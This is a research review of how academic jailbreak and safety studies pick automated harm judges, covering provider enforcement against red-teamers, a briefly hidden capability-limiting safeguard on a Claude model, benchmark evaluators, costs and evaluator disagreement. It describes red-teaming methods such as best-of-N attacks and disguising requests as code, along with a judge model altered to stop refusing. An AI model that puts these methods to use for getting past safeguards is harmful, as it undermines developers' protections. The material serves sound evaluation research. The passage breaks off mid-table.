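### From account suspensions to blocked requests

The most detailed account of enforcement against researchers, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), is now more than two years old. It reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and argued for a safe harbor, a commitment not to suspend or sue researchers who test systems in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew of four developers that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done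 so most often.

Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Their one named example is an artist who showed that Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

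These reports show that suspensions happened, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues gathered them in informal conversations with people who already did this kind of research, and they note that this excludes anyone the terms had deterred. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The research they discuss mostly involved attacks on the developers' own systems, and they report no suspension of anyone who had only used a model to grade text.

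A suspension could still affect grading, because labs often use the same account for attacks and grading. If a student attacks Claude without permission in one project and Anthropic closes the lab's account, the lab also loses its judge for every other project. Anthropic prohibits a banned user from using a colleague's account, and prohibits the colleague from allowing it. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers favored Meta's Llama models partly because they run locally, without an account that can be closed. Downloadable evaluators have the same advantage.

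Some protections for researchers have improved since 2024. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft by Longpre and colleagues, although they found the scope ambiguous. In 2024, Anthropic's policy disallowed "adversarial testing". It now prohibits jailbreaking only "without prior authorization", so researchers can ask for permission. Anthropic's verification programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences also give approved users less restrictive safeguards. In November 2026 it added a rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that the rule does not cover research on models.

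Anthropic has given itself more freedom to suspend users. Under an earlier version of the policy, which ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* reproduces, it could suspend a user if it learned of a violation. It can now do so if it suspects one. A researcher who submits thousands of harmful texts may look suspicious to an automated monitor even if the work is legitimate.

Automatic blocking is probably a more common obstacle than account suspension for researchers who only grade text. Anthropic's safety classifiers can stop a request before Claude answers, in which case the researcher keeps the account but gets no grade for that request. Anthropic now states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

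Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had especially broad safeguards. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, would go to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The share would probably be far higher in a jailbreak study, where malware and chemical weapons are standard test topics.

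How a refusal affects a study depends on how the researchers access the model. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the web and desktop apps switch to Opus and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns the refusal category, but researchers can choose to have Opus answer automatically, in which case the reply records the switch.

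An invented example shows how much the handling of blocked requests can matter. A study has 1,000 responses, of which 200 concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Half of those 200 are harmful, as are 80 of the other 800. A perfect judge would report an attack success rate of 18%. If the provider blocks all 200 sensitive requests, the result depends on what the researchers do about the missing grades:

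| Treatment of the 200 blocked responses | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10% |
| Count them as harmless | 8% |
| Count them as harmful | 28% |
| Have people grade them correctly | 18% |

Letting Opus grade the blocked responses supplies the missing grades, but the study then has two judges with different error rates, and a response's topic determines which one grades it. Grading everything with one model that answers all the requests is simpler. Either way, the researchers can report what happened, because Anthropic tells them which requests it blocked.

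With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to that model and others of similar capability for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It does not train on this data, it logs human access, and it deletes the data afterwards in almost all cases. A research group that has promised not to share the real conversations it grades would have to check whether its ethics approval allows 30 days of storage.

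### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards took effect without notifying the user. It applied to requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing specialized chips for them. Anthropic described this safeguard in the 319-page system card but not in the launch announcement, which listed only safeguards that would notify the user. Those covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

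Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original passage the next day. For these requests Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective, and the user would not see any sign of it. Anthropic named three possible techniques:

- Prompt modification changes the text of the request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that shift the model's internal calculations toward or away from some behavior.
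- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of the model's weights, or adds a few new ones.

According to the original passage, the same model would answer in a weakened form, so a researcher could not have detected the change by checking which model had replied. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly described the safeguard as quietly sending requests to a lesser model.

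Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations might be large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would alter about 30% of their requests (0.03% divided by 0.1%). They may well have been heavier users than average, which would lower that share. But a group that worked on training methods could not infer from the 0.03% estimate that its own requests would be unaffected. The revised passage on the safeguard no longer gives an estimate.

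Researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) collected reactions from open-model developers and from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led open-model work at AI2, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

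Lambert explained his objection more fully in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product and considered the visible cybersecurity and biology filters consistent, if frustrating. He objected to the model becoming less capable without notice, because he could no longer trust it in his own work on building models.

Anthropic had given two reasons for restricting this kind of work. First, it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Second, its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop people willing to break it, while a technical restriction applies to them too.

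Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard when it reversed the policy, and Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to Anthropic, users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

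The security argument has some merit, because each visible refusal shows an attacker that an attempt has failed, and automated jailbreak methods depend on that kind of feedback. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that honest users cannot report a false positive they never see, and that complaints about earlier safeguards had helped Anthropic make them more precise. The piece also questions why Anthropic did not hide the cybersecurity safeguard if hiding works so well, since the potential harm there seems greater.

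Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It told reporters it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. According to the system card's changelog for June 11, requests about frontier model development now trigger a switch to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards. Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new version. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Lambert praised the quick change but thought some of the lost trust would not return.

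Academic work soon triggered the visible version. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had asked Fable 5 to check and repair doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper, but received an answer from Opus 4.8. The answer was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that users cannot rely on their impression of quality to detect a weaker model.

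Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 entirely, but later restored access. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, dates the suspension to June 12 and attributes it to a US government export-control directive.

### What a hidden change could do to a study

Researchers who correct for a judge's mistakes assume that its error rates stay the same. A hidden safeguard can change those rates for some responses, and researchers can't tell from the data which ones.

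Suppose two models each give harmful responses 20% of the time. The judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, so the measured rate should be 19.6% for both. Now suppose the second model's answers contain more code for training AI systems, which triggers a hidden safeguard that weakens the judge, so it catches only 60% of that model's harmful responses. The second model's measured rate falls to 13.6%, which makes it look six percentage points safer than the first when it is not. Correcting with the original error rates does not remove the gap, because the corrected rates are 20% for the first model and 13.2% for the second.

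If the switch were visible, the researchers could find the affected responses and regrade both models with a single judge, but they would have to suspect a hidden switch before they could correct for it. They could check for one by mixing in responses with known labels, but these would reveal a change only if they triggered the same safeguard. Someone who repeated the study later might get a different result and be unable to tell whether the judge or the model under test had changed.

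Fable 5's safeguard probably posed little risk to ordinary jailbreak studies. It targeted requests about building frontier models, and Anthropic expected it to have minimal effects on anything else. Few jailbreak benchmarks include requests for help with chip design or large training runs. The risk was greater in studies of AI agents that do machine learning research, where a judge might read an agent's training code to decide whether the agent had deliberately planted a bug. This is a safety question, but the code looks like frontier model development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that many safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether their own work would trigger the safeguard.

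None of these accounts identifies an evaluation whose results changed. The hidden version was in use for a few days at most, which left little time to run a study with Fable 5 as the judge. But affected researchers would not have known, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no results changed than it would be if the fault had been visible.

Anthropic's current Usage Policy does not rule out a similar change. The earlier version allowed Anthropic to "block or modify model outputs" when a request violated the policy. The current one refers to safeguards that "may block or limit certain outputs", and that passage contains no commitment to notify the user. Fable 5's notices are a product feature that Anthropic built after the complaints and described in a system card, which it can revise. A university group can keep its judge unchanged throughout a study by running a downloadable model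 on its own hardware.

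## Why do university papers use the evaluators they use?

Researchers who explain their choice of evaluator mostly cite accuracy and the ability to repeat a study later. Some also mention price, computing power and judges that refuse to grade harmful text. They rarely mention licenses, and when they mention terms of service, they usually mean those of the models they attack.

### Three benchmarks from 2024

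HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT appeared within a few months of each other in early 2024, and each settled on a different kind of evaluator.

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained their own classifier because they did not trust the existing ones. They expected developers of attacks and defenses to tune their work to whatever metric the benchmark used, so a classifier had to handle odd responses. Many classifiers from earlier studies did badly on the three kinds they tested: responses that start with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. The new classifier beat all of the earlier ones on a hand-labeled validation set, and Mazeika and colleagues called it "the only open-source classifier obtaining acceptable performance". By "open-source" they meant only that anyone could download it. They also worried that closed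 classifiers might change or vanish, but accuracy alone would have led them to the same choice.

HarmBench has a second evaluator for the 100 of its 510 behaviors that are requests for copyrighted text. It compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a passage. Mazeika and colleagues publish only the hashes, and nobody can reconstruct the passages from them, so other groups can check whether a model has reproduced a text without receiving a copy of it from the benchmark. This is the closest any of the three benchmarks comes to designing an evaluator around a legal constraint.

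In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich and EPFL, compared six existing evaluators: a search for refusal phrases, GPT-4, the HarmBench classifier, two versions of Llama Guard, and Meta's Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt. They used 200 responses to jailbreaks, labeled by three experts, and 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B agreed with the human labels about equally often. The team chose Llama-3-70B because GPT-4 was "expensive to query and subject to change" and they wanted other groups to be able to reproduce their results.

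Few university groups could run that judge on a single graphics card. At two bytes per parameter, its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and the largest cards in common use at the time held 80. Chao and colleagues therefore let users send responses to a cloud-hosted copy of the model, and they advertise that the whole benchmark works without local hardware. A group that does this still has to pay the host and accept its terms, but if the host drops the model, another company can serve the same weights, which is impossible with GPT-4.

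Souly and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, built StrongREJECT because they thought earlier evaluators gave too much credit to responses that merely avoided refusing. One paper had claimed a 43% attack success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they mostly got vacuous or incoherent answers. Their rubric gives such answers a low score.

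Souly and colleagues released their evaluator in two forms to suit researchers with different resources. One is a rubric that works with any capable hosted model, including Claude and Gemini. The other is a small trained scorer for people who would rather use their own graphics processor. They chose Gemma 2B as the scorer's base because it fits on one graphics card, and training took six hours on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. A group that loses access to one hosted model can use the rubric with another, although the new model will make different scoring mistakes.

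Providers' terms shaped the prompts in all three benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection, then used the summary as a guide for writing harmful behaviors. Chao and colleagues took their ten categories of misuse from OpenAI's policies. Souly and colleagues kept only categories forbidden by all five policies they consulted, and they warned that such lists go out of date, since OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses. So even a university that grades responses with a downloadable evaluator may be testing for harms that AI companies defined.

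### Reuse and habit

Before these benchmarks, researchers rarely shared an evaluator. Mazeika and colleagues found nine different evaluation setups in ten papers on automated attacks, and only two appeared more than once. But Chao and colleagues report that within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, other researchers were already using its judge prompt, stored jailbreaks or list of behaviors. In 2026, Mu chose six evaluators to compare because they kept recurring in the literature, and all three of the 2024 benchmarks were among them.

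Some of this reuse has a good reason. A group that wants to compare its attack with those on the JailbreakBench leaderboard has to use the same judge, even if a better one exists. Other reuse looks like habit. Llama Guard was the most common classifier in the review by Wan and colleagues, although Chao and colleagues had found that its first version missed most harmful responses. Later versions are better, and some authors may have tested their version before using it. Authors seldom write that they chose a tool because everyone else had, so habit is hard to distinguish from a wish for comparable results.

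Attackers can also practice on a popular public evaluator. Chao and colleagues forbid submitters from using the Llama-3-70B judge to develop their attacks or defenses, and reserve the right to inspect submissions by hand. MLCommons dealt with the same problem by keeping its evaluator private.

### How much would 12 million verdicts cost?

Whether an evaluator's price matters depends on how many responses a study has to grade. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026, University of Chicago) studies best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps making random changes to a prompt until one version works. In the main experiment, Biroli made 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful prompts and collected 300 responses to each version, which gave 12 million responses from one small model. Biroli repeated this with a second model and ran further experiments, bringing the total to more than 55 million.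 Biroli graded the responses with Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, a small guard model from IBM, and checked the largest runs with the HarmBench classifier.

Biroli writes that frontier models would have required more computing power than was available, and that the terms of proprietary models ruled out such experiments. These limits explain why the study attacked small downloadable models, but not why it used Granite Guardian as the judge, because sending a Qwen model's responses to a hosted judge is a different activity from jailbreaking the provider's own model. Cost did affect what the judge saw, because Biroli cut off each response after 96 tokens (short pieces of text), partly to keep the runs affordable.

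The bill for a hosted judge is easy to estimate. If each request contains 600 tokens, most of them grading instructions, twelve million requests contain 7.2 billion input tokens. Providers charge a higher rate for output tokens. A one-word verdict adds little to the bill, but a judge that reasons before it answers, as in the StrongREJECT rubric, might write 200 tokens per response, or 2.4 billion in all.

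The table uses the launch list prices of four OpenAI and Anthropic models. For newer models, the totals change in proportion to price.

| Judge and launch year | Price per million tokens, input / output | 5,000 responses, input only | 5,000 responses, with reasoning | 12 million responses, input only | 12 million responses, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 / $60 | $90 | $150 | $216,000 | $360,000 |
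| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.45 | $1.05 | $1,080 | $2,520 |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | $0.25 / $2 | $0.75 | $2.75 | $1,800 | $6,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | $5 / $25 | $15 | $40 | $36,000 | $96,000 |

The figures for GPT-4o-mini are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, who paid less than a dollar to run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on 313 prompts. At that rate, 12 million responses would cost less than $3,200 to generate and grade. Having human labelers grade them would cost about $22 million at the rate Souly and colleagues paid.

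Price is no longer a serious reason to avoid a hosted judge for a study of 5,000 responses. It was a better reason when Chao and colleagues called GPT-4 expensive, a few months before OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini at one two-hundredth of GPT-4's input price. Grading all 12 million of Biroli's responses, with reasoning, would cost roughly $12,000 with GPT-4o-mini, which a funded group could afford, and $450,000 with Claude Opus 4.5, as much as a substantial piece of equipment.

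Researchers often pay for grading more than once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found partway through the work for *Depth, Not Breadth* that one of their attacks had been sending the same prompt a hundred times to a model set to give its most likely answer. The hundred attempts were effectively one, so the team changed the setting, reran every experiment and had to grade a new set of responses. People who develop attacks may also call the judge after every attempt, long before they have final responses to score.

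A local evaluator has no fee per response, but somebody has to supply the hardware. Souly and colleagues found that their small scorer, running on one A6000 card, was about as fast as the hosted version, which took about 15 minutes for the dozen jailbreaks. At that pace, one card would need about 33 days for 12 million responses, though this is an overestimate because the 15 minutes included generating the responses. A university with a cluster can divide the work among many cards, but a group with no cards may find the hosted judge cheaper.

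Research credits reduce the bill for smaller studies. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered grants of up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has a similar program for outside safety researchers. At the prices in the table, $1,000 pays for about 1.8 million GPT-5-mini verdicts with reasoning, or 25 studies of 5,000 responses each with Claude Opus 4.5. It would cover about 1% of the cost of 12 million Opus verdicts. Applicants wait for a decision and can use the credits only on models from the company that grants them, which may be the company whose models they want to test.

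### Paying for a judge when a guard model was free

Zhang and colleagues also studied best-of-N attacks, collecting 100 responses to each of 100 harmful requests in every test condition. All their target models were downloadable. They first graded the responses with WildGuard, a free evaluator, on their own cluster. They then paid to grade everything again with GPT-5-mini and reported only those results.

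Zhang and colleagues rejected guard models as judges of attack success because WildGuard's verdicts differed too often from those of GPT-5-mini, which used HarmBench's criteria to judge whether the response carried out the request. WildGuard instead reads the prompt along with the response and looks for harmful content or intent. One of the team's attacks disguises a request as a half-finished computer program for the target model to complete. If the model repeats the request inside the program but adds nothing useful, WildGuard may still flag the exchange.

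Accuracy therefore mattered more than price, but the price was probably low. Zhang and colleagues graded 310,000 responses with both evaluators. If each verdict used 600 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the GPT-5-mini verdicts would have cost about $170, though longer responses could have made the total several times higher. The team does, however, call its switch from a weaker judge to a stronger one "costly".

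The HarmBench classifier, a free alternative, is designed to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Zhang and colleagues used it to find disputed examples for their human-labeled test set. They compared several candidate judges with one author's labels on 100 responses before relying on GPT-5-mini. Their argument against WildGuard therefore applies to guard models used as judges of attack success, and much less to downloadable evaluators in general.

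In the HarmBench evaluation code, a failed request to a hosted judge counts as "safe". If a group's credit runs out overnight, the remaining responses all look harmless and the attack success rate falls without any error message. Zhang and colleagues now accept a result only if the number of graded responses matches the number expected, every verdict was readable and the run finished normally. Two of their later control conditions still lost 102 and 44 of 10,000 verdicts. The team calculated that the missing verdicts could change the outcome for at most one of the 100 requests in the first condition and none in the second.

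### Judges that refuse to judge

Developers train general-purpose models to decline harmful requests, so a model used as a judge may refuse a grading task as if it were one. The text it has to grade contains a request for malware or a weapon, and sometimes a full answer.

When Chao and colleagues used a judge prompt from an earlier paper, the downloadable model Llama-3-70B often refused to grade, so they wrote a new prompt. The smaller Llama-3-8B, which would have fit on a single GPU, often refused even with the new prompt. They gave this as their reason for evaluating the 70B model, so the refusals increased the computing power the benchmark needed.

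Mu, an independent researcher, compared six evaluators, five of which need a general-purpose model as judge. Mu used the same judge for all five, an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B that somebody had modified so that it seldom refuses. Mu explains that refusals by the judge would add errors unrelated to an evaluator's method. Using one judge also meant that differences between the five evaluators came from their instructions and procedures.

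Changing a model's weights to remove refusals could also change what the model judges harmful. Mu checked the evaluators against human labels, which would reveal if the modification had made the judge generally unreliable. But without a run on the unmodified Qwen model, nobody can tell how many errors the modification prevented or caused.

Researchers have more ways around a refusal when they hold the model's weights. They can rewrite the prompt, as with a hosted judge, but also retrain the model or switch to a modified copy. If a provider's safety filter blocks a request before the model reads it, a better prompt may not help, and disguising the text could violate the provider's terms. Guard models and the HarmBench classifier largely avoid refusals because their developers trained them to label harmful text.

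### Hosted evaluators that change or disappear

Mazeika et al., Chao et al. and Souly et al. all warned in 2024 that a provider might change a hosted evaluator. This had already happened in toxicity research, where many researchers had for years used Perspective API, a free Google service that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. Google retrained it from time to time to fix weaknesses and biases.

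In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used a newer version of the toxicity-scoring service to rescore the outputs of the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark from Stanford University. The ranking of the models changed, and the researchers concluded that papers that had copied toxicity scores from earlier work might have drawn wrong conclusions.

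In a hypothetical case, an early paper reports that a model gives toxic responses 30% of the time. Google then retrains the service that scored them, and the same responses would now score 22%. A later group tests its own method, gets 22%, and copies the old 30% as its baseline. The method appears to cut toxicity by eight percentage points, although it had no effect. The later group could have discovered this by scoring both sets of responses on the same day, but only if the first group had saved its responses.

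Google has since announced that it will end the Perspective service after 2026. Researchers will then be unable to use any version of Perspective to repeat the studies that used it.

Language model providers offer dated versions, which reduce the risk of unannounced changes. Chao and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4-0613, the version dated June 13, as a judge. But providers eventually shut these versions down. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several old versions in March 2026, including GPT-4-0125-Preview, one of the four standard models that JailbreakBench supports as targets. Access can also end without such notice, as it did when Anthropic temporarily withdrew Claude Fable 5 within days of releasing it.

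After a judge is shut down, a group that has saved its responses can grade them again with another judge, but it can no longer measure the old judge's error rates. It can correct the old results for false positives only if the original authors measured those rates before the shutdown.

A downloaded evaluator remains available as long as somebody keeps the file, but it does not always give the same verdict. Mu ran the shared judge at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, so borderline verdicts could differ in a second run. Zhang and colleagues found that even at temperature zero, their target models gave slightly different answers to identical prompts because of the way the software processed several requests at once. Researchers can measure these small variations by repeating the run, which is impossible once a provider has shut a model down.

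### Can stated reasons show that access terms caused a choice?

Sorted by type, the reasons in these papers look like this:

| Reason | Who gives it | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mazeika and colleagues, Chao and colleagues, Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | A new classifier, a short list of two judges, a new rubric and a paid judge |
| Reproducibility | Mazeika and colleagues, Chao and colleagues, Souly and colleagues | Downloadable evaluators |
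| Price | Chao and colleagues | Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-4 |
| Computing power | Souly and colleagues, Biroli | A scorer that fits on one card; small target models |
| Judge refusals | Chao and colleagues, Mu | A larger judge with a new prompt; an uncensored judge |
| Terms of service | Biroli | Which models to attack |
| License | Nobody | – |
| Habit | Nobody | – |

JailbreakBench offers the best evidence that access affected the choice of an evaluator. Chao and colleagues tested GPT-4, a hosted judge, and Llama-3-70B, a downloadable one, on the same responses and found them about equally accurate. They chose Llama-3-70B, citing GPT-4's price and the provider's control over the model. If GPT-4 had been free and permanently available, they would have had little reason to prefer Llama-3-70B. Because they gave both reasons together, it is unclear whether either would have been enough alone.

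The other cases are weaker evidence that licenses and access terms affect which evaluator a paper uses. Mazeika and colleagues would have used their own classifier anyway because it was the most accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not choose the evaluator that price alone would predict. Biroli cites terms of service, but to explain a decision other than the choice of evaluator.

The absence of licenses from the table is hard to interpret. Downloadable evaluators are free for university research, so most authors may never have had a license problem to report. But authors rarely list the evaluators they ruled out. A student who gave up on a gated model after a week of waiting, or whose university would not accept a provider's contract, would probably name only the replacement. The table also covers only six papers. Three are prominent benchmarks whose developers had unusual reason to explain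 their choices, and one of the six has no university author.

Better evidence would come from comparing groups that face different terms. For example, Meta excludes EU individuals and companies from Llama Guard 4, while researchers everywhere can use Llama Guard 3 8B. If the exclusion affects researchers' choices, EU groups should have moved to the newer model less often than groups elsewhere. A reviewer could check this by counting published papers, without asking researchers for their reasons. Text and image studies would need to be counted separately, because text researchers in the EU have good substitutes and may have had little reason to upgrade.

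## How much does the choice of evaluator change a safety result?

Switching evaluators can change a reported rate of harmful responses more than tenfold, even when the responses are the same. It is less likely to change which of two models looks safer if the models differ clearly. Researchers can isolate the evaluator's effect by grading the same stored responses with several evaluators, or with an evaluator and human graders.

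Two evaluators can disagree because of random error, consistent bias or different definitions of harm. Random errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel in a total, but a consistent bias pushes the total one way. Evaluators that define harm differently can disagree even if neither makes a mistake.

### Twelve million responses, graded twice

Biroli used two downloadable evaluators to grade the same 12 million responses from one small Qwen model. Granite Guardian labeled 4.4% of the responses harmful, and the HarmBench classifier labeled 0.3% harmful. Only 0.12% were labeled harmful by both.

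To check the evaluators, Biroli labeled 500 responses by hand without seeing their verdicts. These came from a separate run of 4 million responses by the same model. A simple random sample of 500 would probably have contained at most one response that both evaluators had flagged, so Biroli took 100 responses from each of five groups:

| Verdict | Responses in the run | Harmful, of those labeled | Estimated harmful responses |
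|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
| Only Granite flagged, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 | 60 |
| Only Granite flagged, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 | 20,300 |
| Only HarmBench flagged | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither flagged | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,400 |

Biroli was unsure about 37 responses and left them out. The last column gives the size of each group multiplied by the share that Biroli found harmful.

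After weighting the groups by size, Biroli estimates that 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged and 88% of those both flagged. HarmBench's flags were therefore much more reliable, but it made far fewer. Of the harmful responses that at least one evaluator flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%.

Those last two percentages leave out the harm that both evaluators missed, which was probably most of it. Only 3% of the responses that both evaluators passed were harmful, but that group made up 95% of the run. That implies about 119,000 harmful responses, four times the roughly 29,000 among the flagged ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 3% is 1% to 9%, or about 41,000 to 336,000 responses, so even the low end is above the 29,000 estimated for the flagged ones.

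The central estimate is that 3.7% of the model's responses were harmful. If so, HarmBench's rate would be too low by a factor of 13. Granite's 4.4% would be close, but only because its errors nearly canceled out. It would have flagged about 149,000 harmless responses and missed about 124,000 harmful ones. Granite would have caught 17% of the harmful responses, and HarmBench 6%. Counting only the responses that both classifiers flagged would have caught 3%.

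These estimates depend heavily on three responses that one person, Biroli, labeled harmful. Biroli counted a response as harmful if it gave the requested content even partially or in a degraded form, and a reader with a stricter definition of harm might have judged all three harmless. But even with no harmful responses among the 96, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. If the four responses in this group that Biroli was unsure about were all harmful, the estimate would rise to 267,000. Estimating the share to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,100 labels from this group alone.

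### Errors that cancel in the total

Two evaluators can flag a similar share of responses as harmful without flagging the same ones. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), which tests a method for training safer models, graded 400 responses with Llama Guard and again with a judge based on a DeepSeek model. Llama Guard flagged 62 responses (15.5%) and the judge flagged 49 (12.3%). The two agreed on 90% of the responses, mostly because both passed 325 of them. Both flagged only 36 of the 75 responses that at least one of them flagged.

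Without human labels, nobody can tell which evaluator was wrong about the other 39. The disagreement hardly affects the overall rate, but it matters if researchers want to study the harmful responses themselves or use them as training data.

Mu compared six evaluators with human labels on two datasets. Three of the evaluators come from the 2024 benchmarks: the HarmBench classifier, JailbreakBench's judge prompt and StrongREJECT's rubric. JailbreakRadar uses a judge that applies three criteria, including whether the response adds anything to the request. JADES breaks a harmful request into weighted subquestions and scores how well the response answers each. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the response and then judges them.

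The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses, each labeled by three people. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of them, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8%. The rates calculated from Mu's other figures are 8% or 9% for StrongREJECT and about 9% for HarmBench. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score, at 81.2%.

The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses, of which people labeled 73 harmful. Its developers removed outright refusals, which are easy to grade. Mu's accuracy, precision and F1 figures make it possible to work out how many mistakes three of the evaluators made:

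| Evaluator | Accuracy | Harmful responses missed, of 73 | Harmless responses flagged, of 257 | False positive rate | Measured rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 6 | 10 | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 8 | 15 | 5.8% | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 18 | 30 | 11.7% | 25.8% |

The human labels give a rate of 22.1%. JailbreakBench made three times as many mistakes as JADES, yet its measured rate is only about 2.4 percentage points higher because its misses offset many of its false alarms.

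How far these errors cancel out depends on how many responses are harmful. If only 2% of the responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, JADES would label 5.6% of them as harmful and JailbreakBench would label 12.9%.

Each of Mu's datasets comes from a paper that also proposed one of the evaluators, so the dataset could favor that evaluator. JADES came first on both datasets, including the one from JailMeter's developers, so its lead probably isn't only due to being tested on its own developers' data. But Mu ran five of the six methods with the same Qwen model as the judge, and JailbreakBench's prompt might do better with Llama-3-70B, the judge its developers chose.

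### When one evaluator is consistently higher

Collecting more responses doesn't reduce an evaluator's consistent bias. Zhang and colleagues graded every response with both WildGuard and GPT-5-mini and compared the results in 31 test conditions with 10,000 responses each. The two evaluators agreed on 87.6% of individual responses. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

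Zhang and colleagues mainly report the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of 100 responses succeeded. On that measure, the evaluators differed by at least five percentage points in 17 conditions, and WildGuard gave the higher figure in 16 of them. Random error alone would have made WildGuard higher in about half.

In the most extreme condition, 99 of the 100 requests counted as successes under WildGuard and 41 under GPT-5-mini. The gap in percentage points was much smaller for individual responses, of which WildGuard flagged 18.2% and GPT-5-mini 1.9%. It was wider for requests because one flag among 100 responses was enough to count a request as a success. Even an evaluator with a 1% false positive rate would flag at least one of 100 independent harmless responses 63% of the time.

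Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias to WildGuard's tendency to flag responses that only repeat a harmful request. The largest gaps came from a defense whose output often restates the request.

WildGuard's higher figures therefore reflect false alarms only if the study is meant to count completed tasks. GPT-5-mini is also an imperfect reference. Its agreement with one author's labels was 0.68 (kappa) on 100 responses, none from the conditions compared here.

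No single adjustment would remove the bias, because WildGuard's figure ranged from 10 percentage points below GPT-5-mini's to 58 points above it, depending on the model, the defense and the kind of attack. Subtracting the average gap would make some comparisons worse.

### What counts as harmful?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took the prompts and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks and tried every combination. They collected one response per prompt from each of 13 downloadable models and reused it for all five scorers. For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the scorers gave these average rates:

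| Scorer | Rate of unsafe responses | What the scorer looks for | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% | Any answer to the question | ChatGLM2-6B |
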